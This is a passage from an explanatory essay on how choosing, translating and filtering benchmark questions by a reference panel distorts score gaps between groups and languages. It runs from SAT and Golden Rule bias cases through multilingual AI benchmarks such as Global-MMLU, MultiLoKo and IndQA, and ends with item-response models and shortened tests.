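The SAT shows no such balance between the sexes in mathematics. Male students did better on 116 of the 120 mathematics questions in Rosner's two tests, female students did better on one, and neither group did better on three.

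A lawsuit led to a similar adjustment for race. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed an Illinois exam for insurance agents sued ETS, which had written the exam, and the state's insurance director. Under a settlement reached in November 1984, ETS had to sort the questions in each subject area into two types. Questions of the first type were answered correctly by at least 40% of Black test-takers, 40% of White test-takers and 40% of all test-takers, with a gap of no more than 15 percentage points between Black and White test-takers. ETS had to use these questions first, starting with those with the smallest gaps, and could use the second type only when the first ran out.

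The limits allowed for chance, so in a tryout of 1,000 people, 100 of them Black, a question with a measured gap of about 20 points could still qualify.

Shapiro was Golden Rule's consultant in the case, and his two co-authors were its lawyers. He told Toch (1984), in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*, that there was no plausible reason to use a question with a large gap when an equally difficult question on the same subject had a small one. Critics feared that the rule would distort the exam's content, but Shapiro and colleagues reply that it applied separately within each subject area.

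A more serious objection is that the rule used the raw gap, without comparing people of equal ability. In the Mantel–Haenszel example, a question that 20% of low scorers, 60% of middle scorers and 95% of high scorers get right, whichever group they belong to, would have no DIF and measure skill well. But the gap would be 25 points, because more of A's members are high scorers. If the pass rates were instead 50%, 55% and 60%, the question would measure skill poorly, but its gap would be only 3 points. Test makers following the Golden Rule procedure would favor this second question. ETS's lawyer, Stanford von Mayrhauser, called it "an unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude from different results that a test was biased.

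He also expected the rule to have little effect, because ETS estimated that the vast majority of existing questions already met the standard. Yet in the first figures ETS published under the settlement, 83% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam, and 74% and 41% passed the accident and health insurance exam. These results can be consistent with ETS's estimate, because modest gaps on many questions can add up to a large difference in pass rates.

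### Which premises the evidence supports

These cases support the first premise of the argument about benchmarks, that test makers choose items based on how a reference panel answered them. A large majority can dominate that panel even when the test maker invites everyone.

The second premise is that the property used to select an item also affects its score. How well this is supported depends on the selection rule. The Golden Rule procedure selected questions directly by the gap between groups. An item–total correlation depends only weakly on that gap when the minority is small, so selecting by it is unlikely to explain Rosner's result by itself.

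The SAT figures give little support to the third premise, that this property carries over only partly to other groups. In the 1999 verbal data, the carry-over from White to Black pass rates is about 0.93, compared with the correlations of about 0.5 between languages for translated benchmark questions. At 0.93, dropping easy questions until the White average fell by 20 points would reduce the 13-point gap by only about one point. Carry-over may have been lower among all the questions that ETS tried out, because selection and DIF screening had already removed some questions with unusual differences between the groups.

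DIF screening is also relevant to the fourth premise, that nothing later in the design cancels the difference. It can remove questions whose gaps between groups are unusual for the test, but it does not remove bias that most of the questions share.

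## Questions written in one language and translated into others

The makers of the SAT and similar exams chose questions partly by looking at how people answered them. A translated benchmark can have a reference panel even if nobody looked at any answers. When English speakers write the questions and builders translate them into 40 languages, the question writers have in effect decided which laws, customs and facts the test covers in every language.

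Most multilingual tests are translated from questions written in one language. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets. Counting each language in each dataset separately, they found that 56% of cases were translations from English, 36% were written in the language itself and 8% were partly adapted. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks gave demographic details about their annotators, so users often cannot tell who was on the panel. Some builders also filter the English questions on models' answers before translating them, which makes those models a second panel.

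### How an English exam yields a score for Yoruba

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) extends it to 41 other languages. Professional translators produced or corrected the text in 14 of these languages. In 11 others, volunteers corrected some of Google Translate's output. The other 16 versions are machine translations.

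Developers use such tests to show how well a model works in each language. Anthropic currently reports that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves 99.8% of its English score in Spanish, 99.2% in Bengali and 98.5% in Yoruba. Since the English score can't exceed 100%, the gap between English and Yoruba is at most 1.5 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, achieves 87.0% of its English score in Yoruba. The 14 other languages Anthropic lists are the ones with professional translations, so bad translation probably explains little of the remaining gap.

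These figures work well for comparing a model's performance on the same questions across languages, since no language can look weak just because its question writers were more demanding. The figures are a much weaker guide to how a model would handle questions that Yoruba speakers would choose themselves, such as ones about Nigerian law or history.

### What MMLU's questions are about

Singh and colleagues measured how much of MMLU depends on knowledge of a particular place or culture. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all, and 200 annotators judged that 28% of these questions required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge to answer correctly. The share for the full test may differ because the sample gave small and large subjects equal weight.

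The culture-sensitive questions were mostly about the West. Of the region labels, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western, and about three quarters of those referred to the United States. In the humanities, 68% of questions were culture-sensitive, compared with only 30 of the 950 questions (about 3%) in science, technology and mathematics.

The researchers then ranked 14 models on the whole annotated sample, on its culture-sensitive part and on its culture-neutral part. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 models changed places on the neutral part, by a total of 3.7 positions. On the culture-sensitive part, an average of 5.7 models changed places, by a total of 7.3 positions, or about half a position for each of the 14 models. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, fell three places on the culture-sensitive questions even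 when tested in Chinese.

Some of this contrast would arise even if culture made no difference. The neutral part makes up 72% of the sample, so its ranking is bound to resemble the overall ranking more closely. The smaller part also has more random variation and a different mix of subjects. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested a different set of 29 models and found that model rankings were almost identical on the two parts of translated MMLU. Those models ranged from under 2 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, which makes a stable ranking easier to obtain.

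Scores also varied slightly more between languages on the culture-sensitive part than on the neutral part. Among high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, the standard deviation of scores averaged 3.9 points on the culture-sensitive part and 3.2 on the neutral part. For low-resource languages, the averages were 6.8 and 6.4.

However, both parts contain only questions originally written in English. Comparing them is like comparing two groups of SNPs discovered in Europeans, those that also vary elsewhere and those that do not. Neither group includes SNPs that vary only in Africa. Researchers need questions from other communities to find out what a translated test leaves out.

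### Local questions in 31 languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, collected questions about local topics. For each of 31 languages, including English, they drew paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (known only in one town or region) to 5 (famous worldwide), and the researchers dropped topics rated above 3.

Native speakers then wrote questions that had short, definite answers and required combining information from different parts of a text. Other annotators reviewed the questions, and two more people answered each one. If either of them disagreed with the answer key, the researchers discarded the question. This left 500 questions per language, or 15,500 in total. Human translators put the 500 English questions into the other 30 languages and the other 30 sets into English.

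This makes it possible to give a model two tests in Bengali, for example, one with questions written by Bengali speakers and one with questions written by English speakers. Hupkes and Bogoychev call the difference in score the locality effect. Their paper defines its sign in two conflicting ways. Here, as in the caption to their chart of the effect by language, a positive value means that the model did better on the local questions. The average scores support this reading, because with the opposite sign Llama 3.1 405B would have overtaken Gemini 2.0 Flash on the translated questions, and the researchers report that the ranking of models did not change.

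They tested 11 models from 2024 on half of the questions in each language, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. The table shows the three models with the highest averages.

| Model | Average score on local questions | Lowest and highest locality effect for a single language | Rank correlation of language difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | −21 to +15 | 0.54 |
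| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | −13 to +17 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | −22 to +14 | 0.64 |

In one language, GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions than on those translated from English. In another, it scored 14 points higher. With 250 questions in each set and scores near 30%, chance alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so it could easily explain a difference of 5 points but not one of 22.

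The translated questions made models look too strong in some languages and too weak in others. The two kinds of question were about equally hard overall, since the locality effect averaged over all the languages was less than one point for each of these three models. The difficulty of the languages, averaged over the 11 models, had a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two kinds of question. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.88, and it was fairly low for the three best. A developer who used the translated test to decide which languages to improve could therefore pick the wrong ones.

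The 11 models ranked in the same order on both kinds of question. Each model's score was an average over many languages, so opposite shifts largely cancelled out, and the averages ranged from 34% to 3%. The top three were less than half a percentage point apart, well within the margin of error, so they kept the same order partly by luck.

Translation quality also affects the gaps. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced the human translations with machine translations, every model's average fell. GPT-4o lost 4.5 points on average and almost 22 in one language. Errors from translation are separate from those caused by the choice of questions.

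### Whether local questions are equally difficult

The locality effect would overstate the bias of translated tests if some communities wrote easier questions. MultiLoKo had different writers in each language, and nobody matched the difficulty of their questions. On local questions, models had their second-highest average score of all 31 languages in Tagalog, spoken in the Philippines, although they have far less Tagalog than French or Spanish to learn from. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked less complex questions.

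A local test therefore has its own panel. A difference of 22 points shows that two panels chose very differently, but not which chose better. Questions written locally can also be selected in other ways. For example, OpenAI used its own models' answers to filter the questions in IndQA, its test written in Indian languages.

The English translations of the local questions provide a partial check on whether low scores come from hard questions, since hard questions should also be hard in English. In the researchers' ranking of languages from easiest to hardest, translating the questions into English moved Bengali from 26th place to 4th, Hindi from 14th to 5th, and Urdu up 14 places to 12th. Unusually hard questions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the low scores in these three languages. The models were more likely weak in the languages themselves.

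Part of this rise is relative. Models did worse in most languages when the local questions were in English, so a language could move up the list because scores in others had fallen. GPT-4o lost about 3 points on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 6.

An English score also depends on whether the model can recall the local facts in English. Even the best models answered only 46% of questions correctly in both languages, counting only the questions they answered correctly in at least one. A low score in English could mean that the questions are hard, or that the model had learned the answers only from text in the local language. Either could explain why Russian fell from 7th place to 21st.

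The check does not settle the Tagalog case either. No language except Russian fell more than five places, so Tagalog questions remained among the easier ones in English. The writers may have asked simple questions, but models may also have been trained on a lot of English text about Philippine topics, since English is widely used in the Philippines.

### Each language does better on its own questions

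In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's general command of a language from its access to local knowledge. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages besides English, using two sets of questions that the models answered in both English and the local language. One set was the culture-neutral part of Global-MMLU, which was originally written in English. The other came from regional tests, and native speakers had confirmed that its questions required local knowledge.

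To allow for differences in difficulty between the two sets, the researchers estimated ability on the log-odds scale described earlier. On the neutral questions, the models in their main comparison did better in English than in each of the 13 local languages, by an average of 0.79 on this scale. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 31% chance in the local language.

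Results on the local questions were mixed, and the gap reversed in Chinese and French. A positive number in the table means the models did better in the local language than in English.

| Language | Neutral questions, originally in English | Local questions, originally in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −0.44 | +0.48 |
| French | −0.37 | +0.42 |

This closely resembles the pattern in genetics, where a population looks more diverse when researchers use markers discovered in it. For weaker languages, the gap shifted in the same direction but did not reverse. For Bengali and Greek together, it went from −0.95 on neutral questions to −0.26 on local ones.

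Zhang and colleagues subtract the first gap from the second and get a positive result in 98% of cases. They conclude that models can access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that their weaker command of that language often hides this advantage.

Translation itself may explain some of the difference. The neutral questions were originally written in English, and the local ones in the local language. If translation in either direction makes a question a little harder, the gap on neutral questions shifts towards English and the gap on local questions shifts towards the local language, so subtracting one gap from the other counts the effect twice. Native speakers rejected poor translations of the local questions, which limits the problem but may not remove it.

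Another way to control for difficulty is to change a sentence's setting but keep its structure. *Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 sentences from FLORES, a standard translation test whose content comes from English. A language model replaced people, places and organisations with equivalents from a particular country, and someone who had lived there checked the result. This produced 27 versions, including Hindi sentences set in India, Germany and the United States.

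The researchers then had 32 models translate the original and localised sentences into English. The models scored only about half a point lower on average for the localised sentences on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. The two versions ranked the models almost identically. Two models lost more than 8 points, and Chen and colleagues suspect they had been too closely fitted to FLORES. In two smaller comparisons, models translated content about the United States better than local content, whatever the language.

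The source of the content thus had a much smaller average effect here than on single languages in MultiLoKo. A model can often translate a sentence about an unfamiliar mayor, but it cannot answer a question about her. Translating questions from English probably does less harm to tests of language skill than to tests of factual knowledge.

### Native and translated tests in the same language

Two 2026 studies compared translated MMLU with tests written in the target language. They mainly examined how models rank within a language, but they also show for which kinds of content a translated test can replace one written in that language.

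Thellmann and colleagues used seven tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They measured agreement between model rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. Tau was 0.89 for a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, so the native and translated tests agreed on roughly 94% of pairs. It was 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events, which means they agreed on about 75%.

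Strong models tend to do well on everything, so the researchers also checked whether translated MMLU helped to predict a model's native score after accounting for its size and its score on a reading test in the same language. It clearly did for four of the seven tests, including the Swedish exams, but not for the questions about Sweden. Those were the only questions without multiple-choice answers, so the format may have contributed to the poor match.

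A test with a large share of local content could still show agreement. About 95% of the questions in the Danish citizenship test required cultural knowledge, yet its tau was 0.82. But for that test, MMLU added little to what size and reading score already predicted, so the agreement may mostly reflect general ability.

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, found larger differences between individual models in Chinese. They used 228 translated MMLU questions and 545 questions from Chinese regional exams.

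| Model | Translated MMLU | Chinese exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.3% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen Max | 72.7% | 85.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2% | 57.2% |

GPT-4o led Qwen Max by about 6 points on the translated questions but trailed it by about 7 on those from Chinese exams. The three OpenAI models scored similarly on both sets, while two of the three Chinese models did much better on the Chinese exams. Lin and colleagues did not match the questions for subject or difficulty, and the Chinese models may be more familiar with that exam style. Still, a stable ranking across many languages, as in MultiLoKo, does not guarantee a stable ranking in each one.

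The researchers also tested whether awkward wording was the cause. They had a language model rewrite 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.1. It rose by 10 points on questions that the three OpenAI models had all answered correctly in English but not in Chinese, and fell by 1.5 points on questions that they had all answered correctly in both languages.

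That contrast is weak evidence that wording matters, because chance alone would produce some of it. If the OpenAI models had already answered a question correctly, their results on it could only stay the same or get worse, whereas their results could improve on a question chosen because one of them had failed it. The same problem arose with the ImageNet photographs.

Some translated questions also need a different answer key. The legal drinking age is 21 in the United States but 20 in Japan, so the correct answer to a question about it can change when the question is translated from English into Japanese. In *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) started with 3,000 English questions and separated those whose answers depend on place from those with the same answer everywhere. The five models they tested often failed on the place-dependent questions.

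In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 2,156 questions in 12 languages. The correct answers depended on the country, and the language was the only clue to which country was meant. The models leaned towards answers that are right for the United States, even when the questions weren't in English. A translated test that kept its American answer key would mark these answers as correct and so overstate how useful the model is to people elsewhere.

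### Why a lower stereotype score does not show lower bias

Translation raises the same problem for tests of social bias. In Kumar's October 2026 audit, described earlier, the ten models had lower stereotype scores in seven other languages than in English. Rewording an item can also change its score, so Kumar first measured how much the averages changed when items were reworded but not translated.

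Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back again, and had a language model reword 100 of them directly. The average score typically moved by 0.008. Rewording raised some items' scores and lowered others, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. If n such changes are random, with standard deviation σ, their average will typically differ from zero by

σ√(2/(πn))

With 360 items, this is also 0.008, so chance differences between items can explain the typical movement. The drop in Spanish was no larger, at 0.007, but the drop in Hindi was 0.030.

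Kumar tested whether translation changed scores by comparing each translated item with its English original. If translation made no difference, each item's score would be equally likely to rise or fall, so Kumar reversed the signs of the changes at random 20,000 times and counted how often the average change was at least as large as the observed one. After correction for the number of tests, 28 of the 70 combinations of model and language showed a reliable drop, but none of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English did.

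Those 28 results are not independent, because all ten models were tested on the same translations. When Kumar averaged the models' scores for each item, the drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than those from rewording. The drops in Arabic, Chinese and French were only marginally larger, and the Spanish result was not detectably different from rewording. The test for individual models can easily miss small effects. It detected an artificial shift of 0.06 in 94% of trials, but one of 0.02 in only 19%.

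Even a reliable drop does not show that a model's preferences are weaker. If they were, scores on individual items would have moved closer to the neutral value of 0.5. But the average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in every other language except Hindi. In Hindi it was 0.08, which Kumar attributes to longer sentences that dilute the effect of a single word. With a scoring method that avoids this dilution, the preferences were about as strong in Hindi as in English.

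Strong preferences can average out to neutral if they point in opposite directions. A model that scores 0.7 on half of the items and 0.3 on the rest averages 0.5, although it has a clear preference on every item. Of the items on which models favoured the stereotype in English, translation reversed the preference in 23% and neutralised it in 32%. Rewording reversed it in 15% and neutralised it in 16%.

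Unreliable scores could also explain why the English preferences carried over so weakly. To check this, Kumar had a language model reword the Hindi and Spanish translations. Scores before and after rewording correlated at 0.84 and 0.82, compared with 0.23 between English items and their translations. The rewordings stayed close to the original text and kept the key words, so this was an easier test than translation. But it suggests that the models had fairly consistent preferences in Hindi and Spanish, and that these differed from their preferences in English.

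The average also omits stereotypes that the English-speaking authors did not think to include. Kumar wrote 21 more items directly in the other seven languages, on subjects such as caste, tribal affiliation and labour migration. These items have no English counterparts, so the comparison could not include them. A model could score lower in Hindi than in English on the translated items and still strongly favour stereotypes about caste.

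## Questions kept according to how reference models answered

The stereotype items in Kumar's audit came mostly from English-speaking authors. Many benchmark builders also keep or drop each candidate question depending on how a reference panel of existing AI models answers it.

Some benchmark builders keep the questions that reference models fail, because a test on which every model scores nearly 100% can't measure progress. Others keep the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, or that best predict the score on a longer test. All these rules choose questions using pass rates, which are also what the benchmark reports.

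### What keeping only failures does to a score

Suppose a builder asks a reference model each question once and keeps only the questions it gets wrong. A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so a question with pass rate a survives with probability 1−a. In a pool with average pass rate μ and standard deviation σ, a share 1−μ of the questions survives. The average pass rate of the survivors weights each question by its chance of surviving:

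(average of a(1−a)) ÷ (1−μ)

The average of a² is μ² + σ², so the average of a(1−a) is μ(1−μ) − σ². Dividing by 1−μ gives

μ − σ²/(1−μ)

If the builder asks the reference model the surviving questions again, its score will therefore be σ²/(1−μ) lower than its average on the whole pool. When every question has the same pass rate, σ is zero and the score equals the pool average, because the model failed the surviving questions only by chance. When the model always passes some questions and always fails the others, σ² equals μ(1−μ) and the new score is zero.

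Now suppose the builder filters 1,000 English questions and 1,000 Bengali questions separately. In each language, half the questions have the higher pass rate and half the lower.

| | English | Bengali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates in the pool | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.70 and 0.10 | |
| Average in the pool | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Questions kept | 200 | 600 | |
| Reference model, stored answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
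| New model with the same pass rates | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The reference model scores zero in both languages if the builder uses its stored answers, so it appears to have no gap. A new model with the same pass rates has a gap of 44 points, slightly wider than in the full pool. The only remaining sign of the reference model's stronger English is that the benchmark has three times as many Bengali questions as English ones.

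A stricter filter can widen the gap. If a question is kept only when three models with these pass rates all fail it, about 22 English and 378 Bengali questions remain. A new model of the same kind would score 0.65 in English and 0.12 in Bengali, a gap of 53 points.

The gap can also shrink. If the Bengali pass rates were 0.55 and 0.25, keeping the same average but halving the spread, the single-failure filter would lower the Bengali score only to 0.36, and the gap would narrow from 40 points to about 33. When the spreads are equal, the score falls more in the language where the reference model is stronger, because σ² is divided by a smaller number.

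Many builders filter only the English questions and then translate the ones they keep. The earlier formula S(1−β) then applies, with S = −σ²/(1−μ). In this example S is −0.11, so a carry-over of 0.5 would narrow the gap by about 6 points.

A different model loses more or less depending on how closely it resembles the reference model. If its pass rates are c, with average μc, its score on the surviving questions is

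μc − Cov(a, c)/(1−μ)

The covariance, Cov(a, c), is large when the two models tend to miss the same questions. If another model also averages 0.80 in English but tends to miss unrelated questions, its covariance with the reference model is zero. It keeps its score of 0.80 while the reference model falls to 0.69, so the filter creates an 11-point gap between two equally able models.

This resemblance may depend on the language. Two developers might train on much the same English text but on different Bengali text. If a new model matches the reference model question by question in English but not at all in Bengali, it will score 0.69 in English and 0.40 in Bengali. Its gap is 29 points, compared with 40 in the full pool.

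### IndQA

OpenAI applied a filter of this kind to IndQA, a test of knowledge and reasoning about Indian culture. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts from India helped create its 2,278 questions, which cover ten subjects, such as food, law and literature. The questions are in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), and none were translated from another language.

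OpenAI tested the questions on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept a question only if most of these models failed to give an acceptable answer. It did this to leave room for improvement, since the best models already scored highly on MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU.

The experts listed what a good answer to each question should include or avoid and gave each point a weight. A model checks which points an answer meets, and the final score is based on their weights. An answer that was not acceptable can therefore still earn partial marks, so the reference models may score above zero.

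OpenAI warns against using IndQA to rank languages, because the questions differ from one language to another. The filter could also distort such a ranking. If the reference models were better in Hindi than in Odia, the filter would have removed more of the Hindi questions, leaving an unusually hard selection. Comparing the number of questions in each language before and after filtering would help show whether this happened, but OpenAI's announcement gives only the final total.

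The company also warns that the filter may disadvantage its own models relative to other developers' models. The covariance formula predicts this disadvantage if models from one developer tend to fail the same questions.

OpenAI instead plans to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models, but the filter can distort this comparison too. GPT-4o was one of the reference models for the whole test, so its score is probably too low. A later model that wasn't used in the filtering would have its score lowered less, which would make progress between the two look faster than it was.

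### Whether the reference model loses more than others

Experiments on English data had shown years earlier that filtering a dataset with a model can put that model at a disadvantage. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models in turn. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

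The filter trained many simple classifiers to predict the answer to each question from a model's internal representation of it, instead of simply asking the model. If most of the classifiers were right, the filter removed the question as too easy. It then repeated the process with the remaining questions. With most of the models, the first round removed more than half of the questions.

Phang and colleagues then tested all 18 models on each filtered set. Most had scored 80–90% on the full MNLI set, but when one of the strongest models served as the filter, none scored above 45% (guessing would give about 33%). The ranking of the models also depended on which one had served as the filter. When a model was tested on questions it had helped select, it usually fell several places and never rose.

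Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, because when every model scores close to chance, a few lucky guesses can change the ranking. But noise would move a model up as often as down, so it doesn't explain why the models used to filter the questions consistently fell.

The same penalty appeared on ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models were roughly at chance. Phang and colleagues had trained a fresh copy of RoBERTa-Large for this test, so the low score came from weaknesses it shared with the original, not from reusing old answers.

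Filtering also selected questions on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and the stronger the model used for filtering, the less they agreed on the remaining questions. Some of those questions may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

Removing the questions a reference model answers correctly also biases comparisons between languages, because the better the model is in a language, the larger the share of faulty questions among those that remain. Suppose that 5% of the questions in each language have a faulty answer key, and that the model matches a faulty key 10% of the time. It answers the sound questions correctly 80% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Bengali. After one round of filtering, 19% of the remaining English questions are faulty, compared with 7% of the Bengali ones.

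A filter that keeps questions the reference models pass should have the opposite effect. By the same reasoning as before, a model's average rises to μ + σ²/μ when the filter keeps only questions that the model passed once. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule for a Japanese test of whether models refuse requests that would violate medical ethics. Of 3,350 generated candidate requests, it kept the 1,935 that at least two of five reference models had refused.

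Liu and colleagues checked whether this had favoured the five model families used to filter the questions. The table gives average safety scores on a scale from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

| Family | Models tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside the filter | 3 | 6.17 |

Only two of the five families scored much higher than the outside models, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT models are probably just safer. They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used in both the filtering and the test, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1, which was not used in the filtering.

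This is weak evidence that the filter did not distort the comparison. With only three outside models, the test could easily miss a real advantage, and a second method gave a 95% interval of 0.03 to 2.11 points for the difference, which just excludes zero. Opus may also be the safer model on any set of requests. Comparing each model's results on the kept requests with its results on the 1,415 rejected ones would be more informative, but some of the rejected requests may have been harmless, and refusing those would have been wrong.

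### Legal questions with the question hidden

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows more clearly how filtering questions by one model's answers affects other models. It uses 11,990 four-option multiple-choice questions from an official Ukrainian exam for candidates for appeal court judgeships. Some wrong options are so implausible as statements of law that a model may be able to find the right one without reading the question.

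To remove such questions, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, eight times for each question and in random orders. Haiku chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov rejected the questions Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on these with the question hidden, so the problem was solved as measured by Haiku's results.

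Other models could still choose many of the correct answers without seeing the questions. GPT-5.6 did so for 51.5% of the same questions. In further runs in November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 34.9%.

| Model | Kept, question hidden | Rejected, question hidden | Kept, question shown | Rejected, question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 80.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
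| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 61.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 78.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

A model can score above 25% with the question hidden without recognising the right option, simply by favouring certain answer positions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the kept questions. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score that each model's position preference alone would produce. Of the 18 models not used in the filtering, four still had at least 8 points left, and the other 14 had 3 points or less.

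The exam has been public since July 2024, so the strong models may have seen it during training. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one of the wrong options and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, so it may have seen some of the exam. But it was no better at answering the questions in those cases than in others.

Haiku's score of 20.4% is below chance because the filter keeps questions on which Haiku's preferred option tends to be wrong. The filter should also lower the scores of models with similar preferences. Across 12 other models, scores did fall more for those that agreed more often with Haiku's choices, with a correlation of 0.89. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation drops to 0.58.

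The filter also changed scores on the ordinary exam, where models see the questions. In a sample of 600 questions, Haiku scored 23 points lower on the kept questions than on the rejected ones, while GPT-5.6 did equally well on both. GPT-5.6 leads Haiku by 38 points on the kept questions, but by about 31 on the whole exam when the two parts are weighted by their share of it. The wider gap may be the better measure of legal reasoning, since the rejected questions could partly be solved without it, but its size depends on which model Ovcharov chose as the filter.

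This result comes from one exam and one filtering model, and filters built from several models might carry over better. Ovcharov, Phang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues also did not measure the gap between two languages before and after filtering.

### Choosing questions that separate models

Other builders look for questions with high discrimination, which separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The simplest measure, borrowed from human testing, is the item–total correlation, which compares scores on one question with total scores. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a corrected version that leaves the question out of the total. They had language models write tests, some in English and some in Chinese, and a panel of usually ten models answer them. Average discrimination ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, depending on which model wrote the questions.

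With ten test-takers, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.3, so the correlation for any single question is very uncertain. Zheng and colleagues average over many questions, which is much safer. A benchmark builder who used these correlations to pick individual questions would often pick ones that happened to suit these ten test-takers.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a more detailed statistical model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

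c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test and b is the difficulty of the question. The probability rises from c, for a very weak model that can only guess, to d, for a very strong one. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability rises around b. It is not the pass rate a used above.

Suppose that guessing never succeeds and the strongest models always answer correctly, so c is 0 and d is 1. Two models have abilities of −1 and 1, and a question has a difficulty of 0. If the question's discrimination is 2, the weaker model has a 12% chance of getting it right and the stronger one has an 88% chance. If its discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%.

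The same selection can enlarge a gap between languages. For example, a model might have an ability of 1 in English and −1 in Bengali, on a test where half of the questions have a discrimination of 2 and half have 0.5. It would score 50 points higher in English on the full test. If the builder kept only the more discriminating half, the gap would grow to 76 points, although the model would be no worse at Bengali.

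This requires questions to separate languages in the same way that they separate models. A question might separate models well in English but poorly in Bengali, for example because a translator made the right answer too obvious. Selecting questions for their discrimination in English would then enlarge the gap less, or even reduce it. The correlations between languages reported earlier were for difficulty, so they do not show how well discrimination carries over.

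Zhou and colleagues estimated these properties for 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. They had results from only 12 models, so they had to estimate four numbers for each question from 12 right-or-wrong answers. Their method pools information across questions, and it correctly predicted about 80% of held-out answers. When they repeated the analysis on random subsets of the questions, the new estimates of discrimination had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 with the originals. But every repeat used the same 12 models, so this does not show whether the same questions would be useful with a different panel.

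The makeup of the panel could affect how the benchmarks rank. Seven of its eight stronger models came from Chinese developers, and the benchmark with the best overall measurement quality was Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge in Chinese. That benchmark may simply be very good, but it may also be especially good at separating models that differ in how much they know about China.

### Shorter benchmarks

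Running a model on tens of thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers look for a small set that gives nearly the same result. tinyBenchmarks (2024) was an early example for language models. Zhou and colleagues also used their estimates to build smaller tests, whose rankings agreed better with human preferences than those from the original benchmarks.

A test builder can shorten a test by relying on patterns in the scores of a pool of reference models. If each model in the pool does equally well at algebra and geometry, the builder can drop the geometry questions and still predict the full score. But a new model that gets 90% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions right would score 90% on the short test, compared with 70% on a full test split evenly between the two subjects.

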